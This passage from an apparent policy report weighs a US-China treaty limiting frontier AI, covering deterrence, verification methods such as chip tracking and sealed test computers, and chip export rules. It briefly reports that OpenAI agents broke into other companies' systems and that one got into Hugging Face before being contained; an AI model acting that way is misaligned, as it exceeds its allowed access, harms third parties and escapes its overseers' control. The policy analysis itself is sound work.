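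### The argument for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the danger is severe and that one country cannot remove it by limiting only its own AI development. They add that a treaty would hold better than informal promises, which fail under competitive pressure.

The evidence of severe danger is largely expert judgment. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Nobody has built such AI, so these estimates could be far too high or too low. A much smaller chance of extinction would still justify expensive precautions, but a long halt would also delay medicines and other benefits. The estimate therefore matters more to the case for the MIRI draft than to the case for banning a few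 uses.

Severe danger alone does not justify a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. The paper finds that the book argues "far less fully" for its further claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent catastrophe and that governments need one now.

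Restraint by one country could allow enough time to repair a known fault. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, the company paused its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI and Anthropic largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards. But one country's restraint is much less useful if safety research needs many years, as Scher and colleagues expect.

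The record of informal promises is mixed. China's restraint after the 2015 cyber pledge lasted only a few years, but most of the nuclear withdrawals that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 went ahead. Those weapons had lost much of their purpose as the Cold War ended. The US and Chinese governments now regard advanced AI as essential, so an informal promise to limit it would be much harder to keep.

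The claim that countries would be more likely to keep to a treaty is the weakest part of the argument. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews several treaties that members have left or neglected. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on missile defences and twice from the Paris climate agreement, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris agreement had submitted climate plans that were due in February.

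Finke expects that a great power would comply with an AI treaty mainly to protect its reputation, unless the members could switch off each other's chips. A political promise also puts a government's reputation at stake, so a treaty is likely to hold better than a promise only if it sets a clear limit, lets each side check the other's compliance and leads to domestic laws that companies have to obey. The argument therefore supports a treaty with inspections, but not a vague treaty that is legally binding.

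### The argument against a treaty

*AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against a binding treaty. It says that cheating on AI limits is hard to detect, so a country that complies will fall behind one that doesn't. It also warns that talks can drift into binding limits, and advises American officials to continue them without signing any agreement.

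On detection, R Street says that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, because the number of parameters a model learns in training does not reliably track its capability. Most treaty proposals would instead count training compute, which is a better guide to capability and requires chips that inspectors can look for. Compute is still an imperfect measure because algorithms improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough to enforce rules. R Street is therefore largely right about today, though better tools could change that.

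The harm from cheating on a treaty would depend on what the cheating country built. If China secretly trained a powerful model and could control it, the United States would fall behind. If China lost control of the model, both countries would suffer. People who fear loss of control therefore have as much reason to worry about cheating as people who fear losing the race.

The warning about drift is less convincing. The United States cannot drift into a treaty unnoticed, because the Senate has to approve it. Officials could drift into a political commitment, and R Street reasonably worries that the Treasury will want something to announce after a summit. But drift does harm only if the resulting limits are bad, so this objection depends on the earlier one about cheating.

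#### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. R Street says that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other countries had organised their navies around the limits.

The timing weakens this account. Members had to give two years' notice to withdraw, so the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, even though Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934. Britain began a new battleship on the first day of 1937, and the United States began one that October. Japan started building the *Yamato*, almost twice the old weight limit, a few days after the Americans. Britain, France and the United States had also signed a new treaty in 1936 that let them use larger guns if Japan stayed out, and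 the Americans used them.

R Street's account is partly right. Japan had been designing its giant ships before the limits expired, and several members had already broken or evaded the rules. The United States had also promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Japan captured both in the Second World War. But Congress hadn't paid for all the ships the treaty allowed, so the limits were not the only reason the American fleet was smaller than it could have been. Finke considers the treaty a relative success.

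The comparison may be less reassuring for AI. A battleship took years to build, so two years' warning was useful. A country that already had the chips could train a forbidden model in months.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

R Street considers the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme worse than Japan's withdrawal, because the countries that obeyed the 1972 ban did not expect the violation.

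The convention had no inspectors, so it is strong evidence against a ban that nobody can check but weaker evidence against treaties in general. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and Scher and colleagues report that its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

The United States also gave up little by joining the biological convention. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme did harm Soviet citizens when anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

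A secret AI project could be dangerous for a similar reason. Its engineers could not ask outsiders to check their work, and they might cut corners to finish before inspectors found them. A treaty that drove the most advanced work into hiding could therefore make loss of control more likely. This is a serious objection to a treaty with weak inspections, and R Street could have developed it further.

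### Whether trust has to come first

MacCarthy and Schonander want some trust restored before the United States and China discuss red lines, while the Center for American Progress thinks that understanding the danger is enough. Scher and colleagues include inspections in their draft because the two sides do not trust each other.

The prisoner's dilemma from the section on trust shows how inspections can replace some trust. In that game, each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suppose both sign a treaty and the United States obeys it. If China cheats and inspectors catch it in time, the United States starts racing again and both get 2. If they catch it too late or not at all, the United States gets 0.

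Suppose that without a treaty, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 2. With a treaty, the United States gets 4 if China obeys, 2 if China cheats and inspectors catch it in time, and 0 if China cheats and they don't. If *q* is the chance that China obeys and *d* is the chance that inspectors catch cheating in time, the United States can expect 4*q* + 2*d*(1 − *q*) from the treaty. It should sign if that is more than 2.

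| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust the United States needs before signing |
|---|---|
| None | Above 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Above 33 per cent |
| 80 per cent | Above 17 per cent |

Inspections also reduce the temptation to cheat. If the chance of being caught were 50 per cent, a Chinese government that expected the Americans to obey would get an average payoff of 3.5 from cheating and 4 from obeying. Obeying would be better whenever the chance of being caught was above one in three. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on catching the violation early enough for the honest country to recover.

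History doesn't fully support either side. McGuire points out that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within a year. Fear seems to have mattered more than trust in reaching those agreements, but neither one allowed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of its missile bases only in the late 1980s, when relations were improving quickly. Governments may need some trust before they let a rival inspect their most secret sites.

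The two positions also partly overlap. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that begins with joint declarations and shared information. The two governments would then set up secure channels, describe their most important AI systems to each other in confidence every year and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. MacCarthy and Schonander could accept much of the early work, although they do not want it to lead to a treaty. Scher and colleagues would also use the years before negotiations to develop and test inspection methods, which would be useful even if neither government came to trust the other more.

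### Getting into a treaty, and out of it

The US president can sign a treaty but cannot ratify it until two thirds of the senators voting approve, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part. Congress can instead approve some international agreements by a simple majority in both houses, as it did with a temporary limit on nuclear missiles in 1972. Congress would probably also have to pass a law applying an AI agreement's limits to American companies. It passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, so that inspectors could enter private factories.

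In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties. The committee follows the Communist Party's leadership, so Xi's decision would almost certainly determine whether China ratified a treaty.

A treaty that both countries sign may never take effect. Three years after the United States and China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. China has not ratified it either, and it has never entered into force. Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether an American president can get a treaty ratified after signing it.

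The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. When President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, he gave six months' notice and did not ask for a vote in Congress. A president might therefore be able to withdraw from an AI treaty without Congress, even if joining it took the votes of 67 senators.

Under the MIRI draft, a departing country would have to remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them during its 12-month notice period. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this. Finke recommends only four months' notice, which is how long the fastest builders have needed to complete a large data centre. He wants members to be able to respond quickly if a country outside the treaty suddenly starts to catch up. Longer notice gives more protection if the United States or China leaves, but it could also keep both bound by the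 treaty while an outsider moves ahead.

The two proposals also differ on how long the treaty should last. Scher and colleagues set no end date. Finke would have it end after five years unless the members had agreed on conditions for raising the compute limit safely. If they were still negotiating, they could extend it by two years. Governments might find a temporary treaty easier to accept, but companies that expected the limits to end could spend the five years preparing to develop AI rapidly afterward.

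### Other countries and open-weight models

Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Scher and colleagues agree that the two must lead, but warn that without worldwide enforcement, developers elsewhere would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Their draft therefore denies advanced AI chips to countries that do not join.

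Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Something similar might work for chip factories if Beijing did not see it as recognising Taiwan as a state.

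Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The MIRI draft would let people keep using these models but ban large improvements to them. Its chip limit gives little protection because anyone could own 16 H100s without declaring them, and those chips would exceed the draft's limit on further training after about ten weeks at full speed, or five months at half speed. One owner would probably not get far, but thousands of people could try, and inspectors would have no list of places to check.

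New open-weight models would be easier to deal with, since developers must train them before release. Tech Policy Press describes a milder approach, in which the United States would require websites and cloud companies to check that foreign open-weight models had passed American safety tests before hosting them. China could adopt a similar system. That might keep dangerous models off the main platforms, but people could still share them privately.

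### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each government would hold back, knowing that rivals could hack or bomb its data centres.

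Under deterrence, neither side would have to sign anything or trust the other. But each would have to know what the other was building, and they could easily disagree about which project was dangerous enough to attack. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre because it misjudged a training run, it could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

This danger would remain under a treaty. The MIRI draft would allow members to use cyberattacks, or military force as a last resort, against anyone trying to build superintelligence, and members would agree not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression. The draft at least sets a limit in advance and gives the accused country five days to explain itself, though members could act sooner in an emergency. But it is uncertain whether China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on its territory because of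 a treaty clause.

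## How compliance with a treaty could be checked

Treaty members would need good evidence before acting against a country accused of breaking the treaty, and an innocent country would need a way to clear its name. The evidence would not have to be perfect. In the game in the previous section, a country did better by obeying the treaty than by cheating as long as inspectors had more than a one in three chance of catching a cheat in time.

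### What inspectors need to find out

A treaty on large AI models would probably begin with declarations. Each country would list the large groups of chips that its companies and agencies own, and report what those chips have been doing. Inspectors would then have three questions:

1. What has the country declared, and do the rules allow it?
2. Is the declaration true?
3. Is the country doing anything it has not declared?

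Suppose China declares a data centre with 30,000 chips and says the chips were used in the spring to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can check from their desks whether the treaty allows that use, but they need evidence from the data centre to check whether the declaration is true, since the same chips could have trained a forbidden model. Even if inspectors knew everything about that data centre, they could not tell from it whether another one was hidden elsewhere.

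*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country determined to cheat will do it where inspectors are least likely to notice, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. The paper also warns that inspectors can confirm that a country obeys a rule without knowing whether the rule makes anyone safer.

### The size of a forbidden training run

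Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If a single chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, it would need about 2.9 million days to reach the limit. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would draw about 40 megawatts.

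Algorithms also improve. The table assumes that they become three times more efficient each year, which is the estimate Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
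| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 MW |

If the limit stayed at 10²⁶, after two years anyone could legally train the model that the treaty was meant to prevent, using only a ninth of the permitted compute. The members could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller projects. A violator could also train on fewer chips for longer. With 9,600 chips and 14 megawatts, the original run would take 300 days.

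A fixed threshold is useful for only a few years. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think verification would mainly give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models spread.

Chips also accumulate during a pause, unless the treaty limits their production. A country with 290,000 chips instead of 29,000 could finish the training run in about 10 days, leaving its rival little time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this accumulation in its model of a US-China pause. In the model, cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about month 32. That date depends on Gan's assumptions, but the same problem would affect any pause that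 let both sides keep buying chips.

### The main methods

The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Who owns chips and where they are | Feasible for new chips, harder for existing ones | How much compute a country has |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Already in use | Few from images, more from electricity records |
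| Inspection of data centres | The number and type of chips | Familiar from nuclear inspections | Layout, security and other work at the site |
| Records of workloads | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Research stage | Models, data and training methods |
| Devices that measure chip use | Whether chips did undeclared work | Early versions, not proven against a determined state | From power use to all the data passing between chips |
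| Interviews and protected reporting by staff | Almost any violation | Could start quickly, but reliability is unknown | Anything the staff know |

### Looking for undeclared chips

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it has to get rid of so much heat. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the sort of equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a 12-metre container.

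Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts in satellite images, but not smaller ones. The evidence for that cut-off is thin, because it comes from one image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a country could hide 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

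In the example above, the forbidden run falls below 10 megawatts after about 15 months. A 100-day run at the limit in the MIRI draft would use 0.4 megawatts. Two other proposals set their limits at 10²⁷ operations, which would take 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts over the same 100 days. A limit that high would be much easier to police but would permit far more powerful models.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records. If analysts wrongly suspected even 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless sites in a country, inspecting those 100 sites would take five years at the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections a year.

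#### Following the chips instead

Inspectors could avoid much of this searching by tracking chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Each country would keep a register of its chips and their locations. Inspectors would pick entries at random and ask to see those chips.

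Suppose a country's register lists a million chips, and it has secretly moved 29,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 3,200, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 940 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent. That is more work but manageable, whereas satellite images are of little use for a site that small. The method depends on serial numbers that are hard to copy and on good records of chips that have broken or been scrapped.

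It also works only for chips on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of the size in the example. A register is more useful the sooner it starts, because fewer chips will have unknown owners. China makes AI chips too, so its factories would also have to admit inspectors.

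### Checking what declared chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, look for hidden rooms and install sealed cameras that show whether anyone has moved equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection highly for a treaty because it resembles what the International Atomic Energy Agency already does. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

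**Records of workloads.** A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the calculations and check whether they got nearly the same result. Repeating 1 per cent of the example run would take about 290 chips for 100 days, in a facility both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of training that never happened. Researchers have some tests for such fakes, but not a complete set.

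A developer's records may be accurate but omit some of the work the chips did. Inspectors therefore also need to know how much work the chips did in total.

Power sensors could show whether chips used much more electricity than the declared work required, in which case they were probably doing something else as well. But if the sensors were accurate only to within 5 per cent, a cheat could use 5,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 without the sensors clearly showing it. In the example, 3,200 chips would be enough after two years.

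**Network devices.** Inspectors could learn much more by recording a sample of the data that passes between chips, but recording all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would produce raw evidence for later checks but would not help find undeclared chips.

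The host would worry that such a device was also being used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, and that the host take apart a random sample of the devices before allowing the rest to be used.

**Security features inside chips.** A chip could keep a signed log of its own work, which would give the most precise evidence. Some chips already have the necessary features, but researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken into similar ones. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's such products. A government that owned the chips would have more time, money and physical access than those researchers. Replacing 4 million insecure chips could cost $120 billion, so devices attached to existing chips may be more practical, even if inspectors needed millions of them.

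In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around both kinds of device until researchers made substantial progress. This research had little funding. One set of grants for network devices in 2024 totaled $4.1 million, about the price of 140 advanced chips.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the timetable. They think that inspectors could check whether data centres follow the rules within a few years if governments made a serious effort, even assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms improve quickly. But inspectors would also need a way to find chips outside the data centres they check, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the part most likely to fail as the limit falls. The more hopeful view is therefore reasonable only if chip tracking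 starts early.

### What employees could reveal

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A government that wanted to hide a similar project would have to keep most of the people working on it quiet.

A treaty could require inspectors to meet employees regularly and in private. If every employee had such meetings, attending one would not identify anyone as an informer. The two governments could agree on a short list of questions in advance to protect other secrets. Baker and colleagues think that these arrangements could begin sooner than the technical ones because they don't need new equipment.

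Nobody knows how well reports from insiders would work as a check on a state. A government could use a small, carefully vetted team, and an engineer in either country who told foreign inspectors about a secret national project might go to prison. Automated AI development, which worried the signatories of July's open letter, would also reduce the number of people who knew what a project was doing. Some would remain, including those who built and maintained the data centre.

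Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and both countries will monitor each other with or without a treaty. The evidence they gather is harder to use in a dispute, because an agency that reveals how it knows about a hidden data centre may lose its source.

### Why inspections may reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse unrestricted inspections because a rival's inspectors would also learn about other things, such as how to attack the sites they visit. Such inspections could remove the fear that the other side will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation for why countries spend so much on arms races when they could agree to the same balance of power for less.

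For an agreement to work, inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it had learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

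Their historical cases fit this argument well. Between the world wars, governments could count each other's battleships with the help of spies and newspapers, so they could limit them without inspections. Limiting aircraft and armies would have required inspectors. Britain resisted this, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

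The cases don't show how often this problem, rather than some other, has prevented an agreement. The arms races in the three settings Coe and Vaynman chose account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure the share of failed agreements their argument can explain. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change also matters. For example, a country that expects deception may take a chance on an agreement with intensive inspections because it is uncertain about a rival's new leadership.

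The conflict between transparency and security looks serious for AI. If China declared all its advanced chips, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working. Beijing might not want that known, just as Britain did not want anyone to see its empty stores. Inspecting a data centre could also expose companies' models, customers' private data and military work.

#### Showing only the answer

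American and Soviet negotiators partly solved the same problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty had more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another instrument, which distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25 by measuring neutrons.

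An AI version would be a sealed computer. The developer would load its model, inspectors would load their tests, and the computer would release only a pass or a fail. A thousand such answers contain 1,000 bits, while the weights of a large model take up trillions, so inspectors could not steal the model this way. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Harack and colleagues propose that rivals build a whole data centre for this purpose and check its equipment together. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

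A sealed computer could plausibly check compliance for models and data centres that a country has declared, provided that both sides can trust the hardware. It would not help find undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors may have to enter buildings that the host never listed, some of which will be military.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can cover sensitive equipment before inspectors arrive at a suspicious site. Inspectors checking an AI treaty could accept similar restrictions, since they mainly need to know whether a room is full of chips. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little experience of how well they work between rivals. Tracking chips from the factory would mean fewer such inspections, which is another reason to prefer it.

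Coe and Vaynman also consider a neutral organisation that would tell each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to believe it was impartial and nobody had infiltrated it. China would have reason to worry about this, because the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspection team in Iraq to spy.

### Training, deployment and military use

Rules on training are the easiest of the three to check, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for months. Further training of an existing model is harder to detect because it can need far fewer chips.

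Inspectors could check large-scale deployment with many of the same tools. They could repeat a sample of a company's calculations to confirm that its answers came from the model it had declared and tested. They could also try any model that was on sale to the public. They would have much more trouble finding one copy of a model running on a few chips, even if its user was getting help with a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues leave such small-scale use largely outside their proposals, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computer users.

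Military use of AI is the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verification of AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Inspectors can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a person chose its target. Drones are also small and mobile, their software is secret, and their owners could change it as soon as inspectors left.

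*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the broader difficulty that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. States want to restrict the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. A treaty could permit a civilian model that is also good at planning air strikes, and inspectors at the data centre would have no reason to object.

In the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding, the United States and China made promises about military decisions, where compliance is hardest to check. Neither government can therefore learn much about the other's reliability by watching whether it keeps these promises. They have promised nothing about large training runs, where checking would be easiest.

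### What the two countries could test together

The two governments could test some methods of checking compliance before they agree on any limits, much as American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. They could start with subjects that expose the fewest secrets.

A chip count would be simple to organise. Each country could choose one university or commercial data centre, list 1,000 chips and let a visiting team check 100 of them. The visitors would find out whether serial numbers are readable without dismantling the machines, how long a check takes and how often records contain honest mistakes. Inspectors would need to know this before treating a missing chip as evidence of cheating.

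The two countries could test satellite detection in a similar way. Each would choose 50 of its own civilian buildings, including some data centres of between 0.5 and 20 megawatts, and the other would try to identify the data centres from satellite images. The results would be much better evidence than one program's failure to find four small sites. Both teams should use commercial images, so that neither reveals how good its spy satellites are.

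The most useful trial would test whether hidden computing work can be detected. One team would train an open-weight model on a small group of chips and declare what it was doing, but in 25 of the 50 sessions it would also secretly run a second job. The other team would have to identify those sessions using only power readings, network records and the declaration.

Suppose the second team caught 20 of the 25 hidden jobs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 59 to 93 per cent, well above the one-in-three rate that deterred cheating in the earlier game. A government with more at stake would hide its work more skilfully, so the real rate would probably be lower. The number of honest sessions the team wrongly called cheating would matter just as much, because a treaty with frequent false alarms would soon lose support.

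Baker and colleagues recommend similar pilot projects, then having the best available experts try to defeat the methods, before anyone mass-produces equipment. Their suggestions include an international competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab would be natural partners for the smaller trials, using chips each already owns.

Trials of some verification methods should wait. Neither government is likely to open a military site for practice, and a trial of security features inside chips could teach each side how to break into the other's chips. Interviews would be hard to test realistically, because volunteers who pretend to hide a project do not risk prison if they talk.

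## Chip controls, competition and domestic politics

American and Chinese testers could run those trials on chips they already own. But they would be cooperating while Washington tries to stop Chinese companies from buying or renting better chips and politicians in both countries worry about falling behind.

### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts usually measure the American lead by how many months Chinese models take to match the best American model's test scores. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to eight months. This is a rough guide to China's lag, since nearly all Chinese models are open-weight. McGuire's figure is eight months.

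The Epoch and British estimates predate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close the model came to the American frontier. The gap may have narrowed since the winter, though American companies have kept improving their models too.

These estimates cover only the models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a stronger one that it uses privately. They also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its chips. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to Reuters. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, China could match an American model and still be able to run far fewer copies of it. A lag of seven months means that the Americans reached China's current level seven months ago, not that China will catch up in seven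 months.

### Whether a lead helps

Some people think a large lead makes cooperation easier, because a country that is well ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Chan's view that Trump's confidence gives him room to approve the talks fits this. McGuire adds that China would have more reason to want limits if it were further behind.

The length of the delays now under discussion gives this argument some support. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. He called that "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a sixth of an eight-month national lead. The United States can therefore stay ahead of China through a delay that may put a single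 American company behind its rivals, but only if the government makes all the leading American companies wait together.

The opposing argument is that a country far ahead has little reason to accept limits. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were in place. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

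That is only one rivalry, and the Washington Naval Treaty shows that countries can sign an agreement that preserves a lead. But Japan resented its smaller share and eventually left, and Beijing expects to catch up in AI. A large lead probably makes it easier for the United States to be careful on its own but harder to agree on limits with China, so it is more useful for parallel action than for a treaty.

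### Who may use American models

Chinese institutions can't use the most capable American models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos before the US government restricted the model. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models under export control law, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use altogether. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but not on Mythos 5.

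Washington got a model off the market within days by treating it as an export, even though the government's testers at CAISI have no power to block a dangerous model. To Beijing, the order would have looked like another way to keep technology from China.

American access to Chinese models also matters. According to Xiao, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face in July. Americans could use the model without asking anyone in China.

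Kimi K3 started another dispute. Some people in Washington suspected that Chinese companies had distilled American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". According to Xiao, whether the distillation happened is debated. If it did happen on a large scale, part of China's progress depends on American releases, and China could fall further behind if American companies kept their best models private.

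The suspicion also makes joint testing harder. A safety tester may ask a model tens of thousands of questions and save the answers, much as someone distilling the model would. An American company that gave Chinese testers access to its model would want to limit the number of questions, or run the tests on a sealed computer that releases only the results.

### The rule of 16 November

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit also applies to chips already installed, so a data centre in Malaysia may need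 permission to take on a new Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). At the useful speed assumed in the previous section, 750 chips would take about four months to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, so Chinese companies can still rent enough for serious work. They can't easily avoid the limit by spreading one large training run over several sites, because linked data centres count together. But a company that rented 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites for separate jobs would probably stay within the rule.

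Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

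The rule may be open to legal challenge. The department's export bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Suppliers now have to keep records of who owns the data centres' customers. This rule is meant to hold China back, but it could also make a treaty on compute easier to check, because inspectors would want much the same records.

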